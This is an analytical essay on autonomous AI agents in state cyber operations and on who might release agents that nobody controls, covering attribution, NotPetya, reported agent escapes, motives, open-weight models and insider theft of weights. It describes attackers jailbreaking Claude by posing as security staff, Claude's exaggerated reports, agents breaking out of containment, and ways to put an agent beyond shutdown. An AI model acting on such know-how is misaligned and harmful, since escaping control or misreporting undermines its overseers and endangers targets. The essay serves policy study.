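Investigators first look at technical evidence, such as the attacker's code, the servers used and any resemblance to earlier attacks. This evidence may lead them to a machine or a known group of hackers, but rarely to the person who gave the order. Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages, informants' reports and knowledge of who stood to gain. Ministers then decide whether to publicly accuse another state.

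Britain took these last two steps separately in February 2018, when it blamed Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack. Its National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". The Foreign Office said the government then also considered the broader context and judged that the Kremlin was responsible.

AI agents make the technical evidence harder to use. An ordinary worm runs the same code on every machine it infects, so a defender who recognises it once can recognise it everywhere. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect agents to vary their behaviour between targets. Attackers can also spread the work over models from several companies, so that no single company sees enough to understand what is happening. The number of agents adds to the difficulty. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that 17,000 people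 were behind the 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, the social network for agents, an average of nearly ninety accounts each.

But agents also create new evidence. A company that runs a closed model can see what its customers ask the model to do. An agent's choice of targets can also reveal who sent it. If an agent spares one country and attacks that country's enemies for months, investigators will suspect that country. To look ownerless, the agent would have to do some harm to its sender's own country.

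### What denial is worth

A denial can help a state even if few people believe it. The victim's allies can cite the remaining doubt if they don't want to impose sanctions. So can the victim's own government, which may not want a fight. Doing nothing looks weak once a government has publicly accused another state, so it may prefer to call the attack a crime or leave open who was responsible.

Doubt can also make a crisis worse. In a scenario from the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the accused state denies everything. Some of the victim's officials think the attack was preparation for a wider confrontation, while others fear retaliating against the wrong country. Escalation becomes more likely because each side interprets the event differently and neither has evidence to settle the matter. Both effects are plausible, since doubt gives a government that wants peace a reason to wait but may lead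 a frightened one to assume the worst.

### "It acted alone"

Until recently, few people would have believed a government that blamed an attack on software acting on its own. That changed with the escapes of summer 2026, when three large AI companies admitted break-ins within a fortnight (Furze, 2026, *Rogue AI*). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that apparently no malicious human was behind the attack on Hugging Face and nobody directed each step. Investigators now have to consider that an attack may have had no human behind it.

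Even a small chance that a rogue agent carried out an attack can weaken the case against a state. Suppose investigators think one state's guilt is 19 times as likely as all other explanations combined. The state is then 95% likely to be guilty, which is about where British intelligence analysts start to say "almost certain". The investigators then realise they left out rogue agents, which they judge to be twice as likely as the other alternatives combined. The odds that the state is guilty fall from 19:1 to 19:3, or about 86%, which analysts would call only "highly likely". An intercepted order to attack would restore the investigators' confidence, but they have fewer chances to intercept one if the agent needs no further orders.

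A government could deny responsibility for an agent's attack in two ways. It could say that the agent belonged to somebody else or to nobody, or it could admit to building the agent but say that nobody told it to attack. Admitting ownership is riskier. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) quotes a security researcher who asked whether "we didn't tell the AI to do that" settles the question of liability. American law has no clear answer yet, but the law professor Ryan Calo said that proving such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Calo was talking about companies, but states have a similar problem. Many accept a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent computers on their territory from being used to seriously harm other countries. Each incident makes a later claim of accident more believable, but it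 also makes it harder for a government to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word "rogue" lets companies like OpenAI avoid blame, because the agents that accessed government databases do not seem to have been restricted from doing so. A state could use the word in the same way. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recounts Sparrow's 2007 objection that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", in which no human can justly be held responsible for a killing. A state that wants to avoid blame might find that gap attractive.

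A government's claim that an agent escaped by accident would not always be believable. Sourbut wrote in October 2026, in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, that agents had broken into systems and out of their containment, but that a full escape remained hypothetical. A government could plausibly blame a brief attack on a badly contained test. It would have more trouble convincing anyone that an escaped agent had funded itself for a year while attacking only that government's rivals.

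### NotPetya

NotPetya was a self-spreading program, not an AI agent, but it shows what can happen when a state releases something it can't steer. According to Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack*, the attackers inserted it into a legitimate program that most of Ukraine's financial and government institutions used. The attack, first reported on 27 June 2017, disrupted banks, power, airports and metro services in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files, so its real purpose was to cause disruption.

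NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine. CFR (2018) reports that it reached about 200,000 computers worldwide through a flaw in Microsoft software, which a leak of tools from the US National Security Agency had made public. Victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk, which lost about $300 million, the American food company Mondelez and the Russian oil company Rosneft. Even so, the security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The British government put the cost across Europe at hundreds of millions of pounds, while the White House put it at billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas.

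Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. Britain did so publicly on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack, and the United States followed within hours. Australia also blamed Russia. The British cyber centre saw signs of careful planning, research and technical skill, according to WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018). Such skill will be weaker evidence of state involvement in future, because a capable AI agent can supply it to an amateur.

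Losing control of NotPetya probably hurt Russia more than it helped. Victims around the world may have made the attack look more like ordinary crime, but so many were in Ukraine that the disguise was never very good. The spread also gave wealthy countries with strong intelligence agencies their own reasons to investigate. The British and American governments might have cared less if NotPetya had damaged only Ukrainian computers. Losses at Maersk didn't help Russia in its conflict with Ukraine, and losses at Rosneft hurt Russia itself.

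Russia faced light consequences for NotPetya, so losing control of the attack may have done it little harm. It dismissed the accusations as part of a "Russophobic" campaign. The White House promised "international consequences", but VentureBeat's *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack* reported that it was not clear what these would be. The United States imposed sanctions the next month and charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, but no country treated the attack as an act of war. Governments showed this restraint after they had named Russia, so doubt about who was responsible can't explain it. They did not want a wider conflict with a nuclear power. A state studying the case might reasonably conclude that it could survive exposure and didn't need to give up control to avoid it.

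### What states want from autonomous agents

In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published a report on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", systems that could run a whole hacking campaign without human supervision. At a minimum, they could match ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a summary by the same writers in Just Security, says such agents could be feasible before the end of the decade. The break-ins of the following summer suggest that this forecast was, if anything, cautious.

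The institute expects states to be the first to use these agents, because early versions would cost tens of millions of dollars and need rare expertise. States have strong incentives to pay. Skilled hackers are scarce, and Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion as Russia used up the resources it had prepared. Agents could work on many targets at once and spend months inside a network, collecting intelligence or waiting for a war.

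Deniability is another incentive, and the institute uses it to make the best argument for loosening control. People leave traces when they set up an agent's servers or restart it after a shutdown, and messages between an agent and its operators can expose them both. The institute therefore thinks states may give agents more independence and may send them into enemy networks without regular contact. But states can reduce the risk of exposure by contacting an agent rarely, without destroying their means of contacting it.

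The institute also treats loss of control as a danger to the state that deploys the agent. The agent's goals might drift, an enemy might take it over, or it might interact with other agents in ways nobody predicted. The institute thinks that without an effective way to prevent this, the United States and China might not deploy such agents, or might prefer separate tools for single tasks, which are easier to control. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army's cyber institute, describes a "control deficit" that hinders responsible use. They are trying to reduce that deficit, whereas deliberately releasing an agent no one controls would make it permanent.

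Control matters most in a crisis. Cyber operations have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because people could pause, redirect or abort them. The institute mainly fears that an agent aimed at an ordinary military network could disrupt a system that also serves nuclear forces. The victim might take this for the start of a nuclear attack and have only minutes to decide how to respond. A government that had released the agent without keeping control of it could not halt it, and could explain what had happened only by admitting that it had sent the agent.

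### An operation with people in charge

The best-documented state operation with AI agents had human supervisors. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into only a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

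People made the decisions that mattered most to the sponsor. They chose the targets and tricked Claude into helping by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. They then approved each move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords in sensitive systems, and the final choice of what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. A person can supervise many agents at that rate, so the group needed little labour to keep control.

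The group also needed supervisors because Claude's reports were sometimes exaggerated. They included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries. Some outside researchers have therefore questioned how effective the campaign was, according to Just Security. Models have improved a great deal since then, so there is less need for supervisors to check their work, but a spy agency would still want to choose whom to spy on.

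Handing most of the work to agents did not stop people from suspecting a state. Anthropic could ban the group's accounts and publicly link it to China, which it could not have done if the group had used an open-weight model. But in 2026 Taiwan announced what it called a "first-of-a-kind" AI-assisted attack, and suspicion again fell on groups linked to China, another Just Security article reports.

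### Agents that only look ownerless

A state that wants to distance itself from an agent can keep secret control, hand the agent to a proxy or really release it.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the agent | What the state gains | Main danger to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret control | The state | Doubt about who is responsible, without losing control | Investigators find the hidden link |
| A proxy runs it | The proxy, and perhaps the state through pressure on the proxy | Somebody else to blame | The proxy pursues its own interests |
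| Real release | Nobody | No later orders for anyone to intercept | The state can't redirect or end the attack |

Most states would secretly keep control of an agent rather than release it. If investigators can't tell a secretly controlled agent from a released one, the state gets much the same deniability from either. It benefits as long as others are unsure, whereas blockchain builders have to prove to customers that they can't interfere with an agent, which is very hard to do while keeping a key.

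Releasing an agent would eliminate only some of the evidence of who was responsible. Investigators could not intercept later orders or find a working key, but they could still learn who built, paid for and launched the agent. A defector from the original team could reveal all of this years later.

Releasing an agent also creates a risk that it will harm the state that released it. Suppose sanctions would cost the state $1 billion, and other countries have a 50% chance of identifying it as the sender if it keeps control of the agent and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Release then saves $100 million on average. But if there is a 2% chance that the agent will do $10 billion of damage to the state, for instance by attacking its banks or provoking a war, release also adds an average cost of $200 million. On these numbers, release would leave the state $100 million worse off on average.

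Many operations would also be pointless without control. In one dataset the institute cites, espionage made up about 60% of the state-sponsored cyber incidents that governments or researchers had publicly attributed. A spy agency needs its AI agent to send information back. Another 28% of the incidents were disruption, and 11% caused more serious damage. Agents could do these jobs without reporting back, but their sender would still usually care about the target and the timing. An attack on a power grid might help at the start of an invasion but seriously embarrass the attacker during peace talks.

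Using proxies is more realistic than secret control. Governments already use contractors and friendly criminals so they can deny responsibility, and the institute expects such groups to be among the earliest users of highly autonomous agents, with weaker oversight. Members of APT41, a Chinese state-linked contractor group, have used ransomware against video game companies for their own profit. The institute thinks a state like Russia might supply proxies with agents but would probably keep the best ones for itself.

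An agent run by a proxy still has an owner. But a proxy such as a small contractor may have poor safeguards, and it may lose its government's protection or go out of business. It might then abandon the agent, or protect itself by destroying the keys needed to control the agent. A government could cause a release this way without intending to, and it might not know the release had happened.

### When a weak or desperate state might let go

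A weak state has more reason than a strong one to consider a real release. It has more to fear from retaliation, so it should value deniability more. It also has less to lose from an agent that attacks at random if few of its businesses and public services depend on the internet. North Korea fits this description better than most countries. But North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and an agent that nobody controlled might not hand over what it stole.

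A weak state might instead shelter an agent that someone else had lost control of, in return for money or stolen secrets. The institute calls this highly speculative and thinks most governments would find it too risky, though North Korea might be an exception. A government that provides the building and electricity can also cut them off, so the agent would again be under someone's control.

A regime that expects to fall has less reason to keep control of an agent, because it won't be able to use that control for much longer. It also gains little from deniability, because it has no reason to fear later sanctions. Its motive would more likely be revenge or a wish to keep fighting after defeat. Such a regime might accept an agent that attacked indiscriminately, especially if its leaders no longer cared what happened to their own country.

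A regime could also threaten to release agents if anyone attacked it, and the threat might be more frightening if nobody could stop the agents once released. But the regime would have to announce the threat, so it could not plausibly deny responsibility. It would also have to convince its enemies that the agents could do serious damage. The institute notes that a state can't easily prove it has access to an enemy's networks without showing the enemy what to fix. A released agent would also be a poor bargaining tool, because the regime could not offer to stop it in return for concessions.

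Officials could release an agent without their government choosing to. As a regime collapsed, intelligence officers might destroy keys and records to avoid prosecution and leave their AI agents running. This is probably the most likely way for a state's agent to end up without an owner, since it requires only that officers be frightened and rushed. There is no public evidence that any government or its officials have done this, though investigators might have trouble telling a successful release from an escape.

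## Which motives come with the skill and money to act

A government can pay for a far more capable agent than a hobbyist or a grieving chatbot user can, but it also has more to lose by giving up control. The table's skill and money columns describe a typical person or group with each motive, and the last column rates the evidence that such people would release an agent. That evidence is usually much weaker than the evidence that such people exist.

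| Motive | Does the aim need an ownerless agent? | Has anyone tried? | Typical skill | Typical money | Access to strong models | Evidence that they would release one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning users' trust | Sometimes, though an unstoppable contract is often enough | Partly, with time limits or kill switches | High | Moderate to high | Open-weight, or closed through a provider | Moderate |
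| Carrying out a dead person's wishes | Only if they distrust the living | No, only simulated wills | Low | Moderate | Open-weight | Weak |
| Art | Rarely, since staging usually works | Only with human keepers | Mixed | Low, with a few fortunes | Open-weight | Weak |
| Curiosity and research | Rarely | Partly, mostly with an off switch | High for researchers, mixed for hobbyists | Low to moderate | Both kinds | Moderate |
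| Accelerationism and successionism | Rarely | No known attempt | High among leading advocates | High for a few | Some work at AI companies | Weak |
| Worship of AI | No | No known attempt | Mixed | Low | Open-weight | Very weak |
| Belief that software is harmless | No, but it removes reasons not to | Stated plans only | Unknown | High for some, by one account | Unknown | One report |
| Freeing an AI | Yes, for those who think it should run its own life | No known attempt | Mostly low | Low | Open-weight, more for insiders | Weak |
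| Attachment to a retired model | No | Copied personas, not agents | Mostly low | Low | Imitations of the original | Very weak |
| Destroying humanity | Only after the releaser's death or arrest | ChaosGPT, perhaps as a stunt | Mostly low | Low | Open-weight, retrained not to refuse | Weak |
| Profit | Rarely, except to sell a token | Automated crime with someone in charge | Mixed | High for leading gangs | Both kinds | Weak |
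| Deniability for a state | Rarely | No known attempt | Very high | Very high | The best available | Weak |

People with a strong reason to give up control of an agent rarely have the means to build a capable one. Someone who expects to die in an attack, or who thinks a model has a right to run its own life, usually lacks the skill and money. Ransomware gangs and spy agencies have experts and money, but they want the agent to pay them or report to them. Blockchain builders are the main exception. They know how to put keys and money beyond anyone's reach, and some of their customers want this.

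Money can make up for a lot of missing skill. Agents have so far struggled to earn enough to cover their running costs, and OpenLife's six agents needed an allowance. A rich releaser can cover those costs in advance. At a dollar an hour, $1 million would run one model for about 114 years, although the agent would still have to find hosts willing to run it and avoid being tricked out of the money. A smaller sum might be enough if the agent can add to it. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can get by with being profitable only occasionally or in one narrow field.

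Hiring skilled people is riskier, because a programmer asked to build something no one can stop may refuse or tell the police. But AI coding agents can now do some of that work, and free software covers much of the rest.

### People who say they intend to do it

Dean Ball gives the most direct report of anyone planning a release. In a Hyperdimensional essay written after the attack on Hugging Face, he says he has met people, "some of them quite well-resourced", who told him they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some would do it as a kind of performance art. Others have what he calls a "fanatical commitment" to the idea that computation can never be unsafe.

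Ball heard these statements himself, but he doesn't name the people, say how many there were or explain how they would do it. "Well-resourced" could mean having $100,000 to spare or having a billion. The speakers might have been boasting, or trying to provoke a policy writer who worries about such things. They might also call an agent self-sovereign but secretly keep a key to it.

Some caution is warranted because planned releases would support Ball's argument that self-sovereign AI is inevitable. But he mentions them in only one sentence, after describing how agents might escape from AI companies, and his argument hardly depends on it. He also thinks such releases may one day count as crimes or grave sins, so the conversations he reports probably took place.

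One account of this kind is enough to show that a few people have expressed the intention, so it is no longer safe to assume that nobody would want to. How common the intention is, whether these people are serious and whether they could build a swarm that lasted a week all remain unknown. The motives Ball heard are also a little surprising. An artist can nearly always stage autonomy without giving up control, and believing that software is harmless isn't a reason to release it. If the account is accurate, some of the people closest to acting don't have the best arguments for giving up control.

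### Multiplying people, willingness and means

A simple model helps to compare a large group that has few resources with a small one that has many:

expected capable releases = N × a × m

Here N is the number of people with a motive, a is the share of them who would act on it if they could, and m is the share of those willing people who have the means to make a capable agent.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 1% would release an agent if they could, and 0.1% of those have the means. The expected number of releases is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1. In a second hypothetical group of only 100 people, 1% would also release an agent if they could, but half of those have the means, so the expected number is 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second group is a hundredth of the size but has five times as many expected releases. If each person decides independently, the chance of at least one release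 is about 10% for the first group and 39% for the second.

If better tools raise the first group's share with the means tenfold, to 1%, its expected number of releases rises to 1.0, twice that of the second group. The second group's share with the means can at most double, because it is already 50%. As capable agents become easier to make, the ranking therefore depends less on who has skill and money and more on how many people have each motive and how willing they are to act.

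The large group could be people who think some current AI is sentient, and the small group could be blockchain builders with experience of sealed hardware. The real numbers are unknown, and willingness to act is the hardest to estimate. Researchers can survey people about whether they think an AI can suffer, but they would learn much less by asking whether people would commit a possible crime on its behalf.

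Falling costs can also raise willingness. Someone who would never spend $50,000 on a joke might spend $50. If the first group's willingness doubled while its means rose tenfold, it would produce an expected 2.0 releases.

Willingness and means can also be correlated within a group. A person who badly wants to free an AI may spend two years learning how, so the most willing people could be unusually capable. Among people who want to destroy humanity, the most willing are probably less capable, because isolation and despair make long technical projects harder. So m has to be the share of *willing* people who have the means, not the share of everyone with the motive who has them.

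The model counts releases but doesn't measure how much harm each would do, so an agent that sells posters counts the same as one that a spy agency built to sabotage power grids. A state might be a hundred times less likely than a group of artists to release an agent and still be the greater danger. Even a small number of releases could be cause for concern. Qu and colleagues point out that early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) looked marginal but had lasting effects, and that an agent able to copy itself could matter far more than one would expect from such small numbers.

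### When one person decides for everyone

If a hundred people could each release an agent and ninety-nine decide against it, the last one can still go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom could take some step alone. Each person's estimate of the step's value contains a random error. If the step is actually harmful, the person most likely to take it is the one who overestimates its value the most. Adding people makes a large overestimate more likely, even if nobody is selfish and people are as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it.

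If each of N people independently has a chance p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people each have a 1% chance of releasing an agent, the chance of at least one release is 9.6%. With a hundred people, it is 63%. Ten people who each have a 1% chance every year also reach 63% after ten years. The few people Ball met could matter more than thousands of sympathisers. If there were five of them and each had a 10% chance of carrying out the plan, the chance of at least one release would be 41%.

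One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Ball also compares self-sovereign AI to a new species, but one introduced to the whole digital world.

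Bostrom and colleagues argue that anyone in this position should need more than a favourable first impression before acting. In one version of their model, the only person able to act should go ahead if the benefit looks greater than zero, but if four people are able to act, each should wait until it looks greater than the size of a typical error. A would-be releaser can also ask why nobody else has done it. That question is less useful for a new technology, because the others may have lacked the tools until recently. For example, the absence of ownerless agents in 2024 is very weak evidence that anyone chose not to release them.

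### Where independence fails

The 63% figure assumes that each person decides independently. In reality, these people read the same essays, use the same models and react to the same news. In an extreme case, all hundred people would release agents if a government banned open-weight models, and otherwise none would. If the chance of a ban is 1%, the chance of at least one release is also 1%, not 63%, but a ban would lead to a hundred releases. The expected number of releases is one in both cases. Shared causes therefore raise both the chance of a year with no releases and the chance of many releases at once.

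People also imitate each other. Other criminals built their own versions of Mirai once its source code was public, and a successful release of an uncontrolled AI agent could similarly encourage more. A release that ended in deaths and a long prison sentence would probably deter some people.

The formula also assumes that all hundred people have the same 1% chance of releasing an agent. If ninety-nine would never do it and one certainly would, the average is still 1%, but a release is certain. Real groups are probably closer to this than to having equal chances. If people decide independently, a 1% average means at least a 63% chance of a release.

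Bostrom and colleagues describe a related problem with letting everyone capable of a step vote on it. People who think the step is a bad idea may never have bothered to acquire the ability, so the vote is biased towards taking it. The same bias applies to ownerless agents, since somebody who knows how to put an agent's keys beyond anyone's reach has usually spent months on it because they liked the idea. Asking fellow builders for a second opinion is therefore a weaker check than it seems, and it would be better to ask people who would have to live with the agent.

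The theory of mistaken good intentions fits builders, successionists and people who want to free an AI, because most of them believe that others would benefit. It doesn't fit a gang that wants money or a person who wants everyone dead, because neither is aiming at the common good. The formula for P still applies to them, but appealing to the common good won't dissuade them.

### Whether acting alone is usually bad

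Institutions often catch one person's mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials are designed to find such problems. Markets also depend on people who pursue ideas that most others think worthless. Armstrong accepts the theory of the unilateralist's curse but thinks it matters mainly for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, where society lacks such protection. He names future AI as a case of all three. An ownerless agent fits especially well, because no one else can withdraw it after release.

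*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has mostly been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history might not have gone better if people had always followed their advice, which supports the essay's case. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they also say that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that the curse could be real and still have done good if people in the past were too deferential for other reasons.

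The critic has a good point about dissent in general, but it gives little support to releasing an ownerless agent. Ellsberg could not have informed the public while keeping the power to take the information back, whereas a maverick with an unpopular idea for an AI agent can nearly always try it with an agent they control, and correct it if the majority turns out to be right. The historical case supports defying the consensus about what to build. Giving up the ability to shut the agent down is a separate decision that most of the motives don't require.

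### The people whom incentives don't reach

A sensible person would release an ownerless agent only if it served their aims, but not everyone is sensible. The encyclopedia article *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes Nick Bostrom's claim, from his 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", that for any action, however imprudent, immoral or self-defeating, there is "some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". He was most worried about people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If a technology ever made that easy, and governments couldn't catch people in advance, somebody would do it regardless of the penalty.

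Suppose one person in a hundred million belongs to this fraction, or about 80 of the world's eight billion people. If one in a thousand of them has the means, the expected number of attempts is 0.08, and if one in ten does, it is 8. Threats of punishment would change neither figure, because this group by definition consists of people whom such threats don't deter. Only restricting the means or finding these people before they act would reduce the number of attempts.

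It is hard to deny that somebody, somewhere, would be willing to do almost anything. The argument is weaker on ability, because wanting to exterminate humanity doesn't make anyone able to. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making it steadily easier for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction. He also warns against relying too heavily on government as the remedy, because powerful governance has dangers of its own.

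The evidence on AI agents partly supports both Bostrom and Hanson. Releasing an agent has become easier, as Bostrom would expect, but nobody has shown that an individual's agent could devastate civilisation, and defenders have AI too. Hanson's worry about governance is reasonable, since a state able to watch everyone who rents a server could do great harm.

Bostrom's sentence also applies to much less dramatic acts. Releasing a harmless-looking agent for no good reason is imprudent and often self-defeating, so some fraction of people will do that too. This perhaps best explains the people Ball met. It also weakens the case for relying on the law. Qu and colleagues expect liability to discourage people who want to comply, but not necessarily experimenters, ideologues or people with malicious aims, especially if a release costs little.

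### What cheaper and better open models change

Few of these people can build a model, so most of them depend on what others publish. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long they have to wait, by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

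This lag shrank at first. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the first open model to catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was Llama 3.1 in July 2024, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than a year old. By December 2024 an open model had practically matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

Since then there has been no steady trend. The table gives the lag on the day each model's weights became public, by Raschka's measure.

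| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index. Another Epoch AI estimate, which uses the gap between the older models o3 and GPT-5 as its yardstick, is three months. If anything, these figures suggest a slightly longer lag in 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how an agent would handle unfamiliar work. The analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1.

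More people can gain the means to release such agents even if the lag between open and closed models doesn't shrink. If open models stay three months behind, anyone can download today what only a few companies could offer three months ago. For a task of fixed difficulty, such as renting a server and moving to it, open-weight models will become capable enough soon after closed ones do.

The lag between open-weight and closed models matters more when an ownerless agent has to compete. If it runs on an open-weight model, it would compete for work with agents running on better closed models, and security teams could use those closed models to find it. If the lag stays constant, the agent stays at the same disadvantage even as open models improve. Cheap, capable open models therefore help someone launch an agent more than they help the agent survive.

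Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, the kind of work an agent might do to support itself. But closed companies may pull ahead in some areas by training directly on their users' feedback, and someone who has given up control of an agent can't give it comparable training.

Price matters as much as quality. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the model's price through Moonshot's own service as $2 per million tokens (pieces of text) read and $10 per million written, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. *키미 K3.1 프로* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, gives Kimi's average cost per test task as $2.11. Opus 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much, though it is faster and gives shorter answers. A releaser with $10,000 could pay for about 4,700 such tasks with Kimi or about 1,700 with Opus.

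Ball calls running costs the only intrinsic limit on how far AI agents can multiply, because ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy and run. Every fall in price loosens that limit and lets poorer people run agents. A tenfold fall makes no difference to a spy agency that could already afford an agent, but it would let a student with $500 run one for as long as someone with $5,000 can now.

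Rich releasers still have an advantage because they can afford their own hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than five times the upper estimate for GPT-4o, which was already too large for an ordinary home computer. Using the model through its developer, Moonshot, is much cheaper than running a private cluster of servers, but Moonshot can close an account. A releaser without much money has to choose between the best open model, hosted by a company that can cut the agent off, and a much weaker one that runs on cheap machines. Because the weights are public, other companies can host the model too, so an agent cut off by one might be able to move to another.

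A weaker model may be enough to cause damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Many hobbyists and most people with a grudge could afford one such attack.

Relying on a closed model is risky for an agent meant to outlast its maker. In mid-2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American export-control order required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This in effect disabled both models for all customers. An ownerless agent that depended on either would have stopped working that day, and no one would have been there to move it to another model.

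Groups that already have money and experts gain least from these changes. Those who gain most are people who want to free an AI, hobbyists, and people who want to hurt others. These groups may be large or willing to act, but they have had little money or skill. They could overtake the blockchain builders, as the larger group did in the invented example. It is hard to say when, because nobody has measured what share of any group can already release an agent that no one controls.

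### Insiders at AI companies

Employees of AI companies may not have to wait for open models to catch up. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score with private models before releasing anything. Some employees can use those models, and a few may be able to copy the weights. They also know how to run a large model, which is rare among people who merely sympathise with one.

Some employees of AI companies have already shown signs of several of these motives. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that the company's chatbot was a person, and staff from three leading companies attended Daniel Faggella's symposium on a successor to humanity. Neither case involved an attempt to take a model, and attending a symposium is very weak evidence of what someone believes or intends. But an employee who thinks the company is mistreating a model has a reason to free it and a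 chance to do so.

An insider who stole a model would have only a temporary lead. Suppose a company keeps a model private for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months later. Someone who stole it on the first day would have about seven months before anyone else could download an equally capable model. That could be long enough for a criminal or a saboteur, but it would matter much less to someone who wants an agent to run for decades, because they could get the same ability legally by waiting. The thief would also need a lot of hardware, and would have committed a serious crime against a company with strong reason to find them.

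Skilled employees can more easily resign, download an open-weight model and use what they know than steal their company's model. The open-weight model would be a few months behind the one they could have stolen. A company's security department cannot prevent this, so guarding weights reduces the danger from stolen models more than the danger from people who know how to use models.

The number of people who could act alone also matters inside a company. Suppose 200 employees could each copy a model alone, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 18%. If copying takes two people, the chance that at least two of the 200 are willing is below 2%. They would also have to find each other, which means one would have to tell a colleague about the plan before knowing how the colleague will react.

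Bostrom and colleagues describe the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one person can block a step that the others want. This is a nuisance in committees, but it would help here because one unwilling employee could stop a theft. A two-person rule is less effective if the two people's decisions aren't independent. For example, a company-wide dispute over how to treat a model could make several employees willing to take part at once, and they would probably already know each other from the dispute.

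Governments can restrict insiders too. The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers also covered the company's own foreign employees. But nationality is a poor predictor of who might want to free an AI or hand the world over to one. A rule based on it shuts out many people who would never have taken the model, and it doesn't stop a citizen from taking it.
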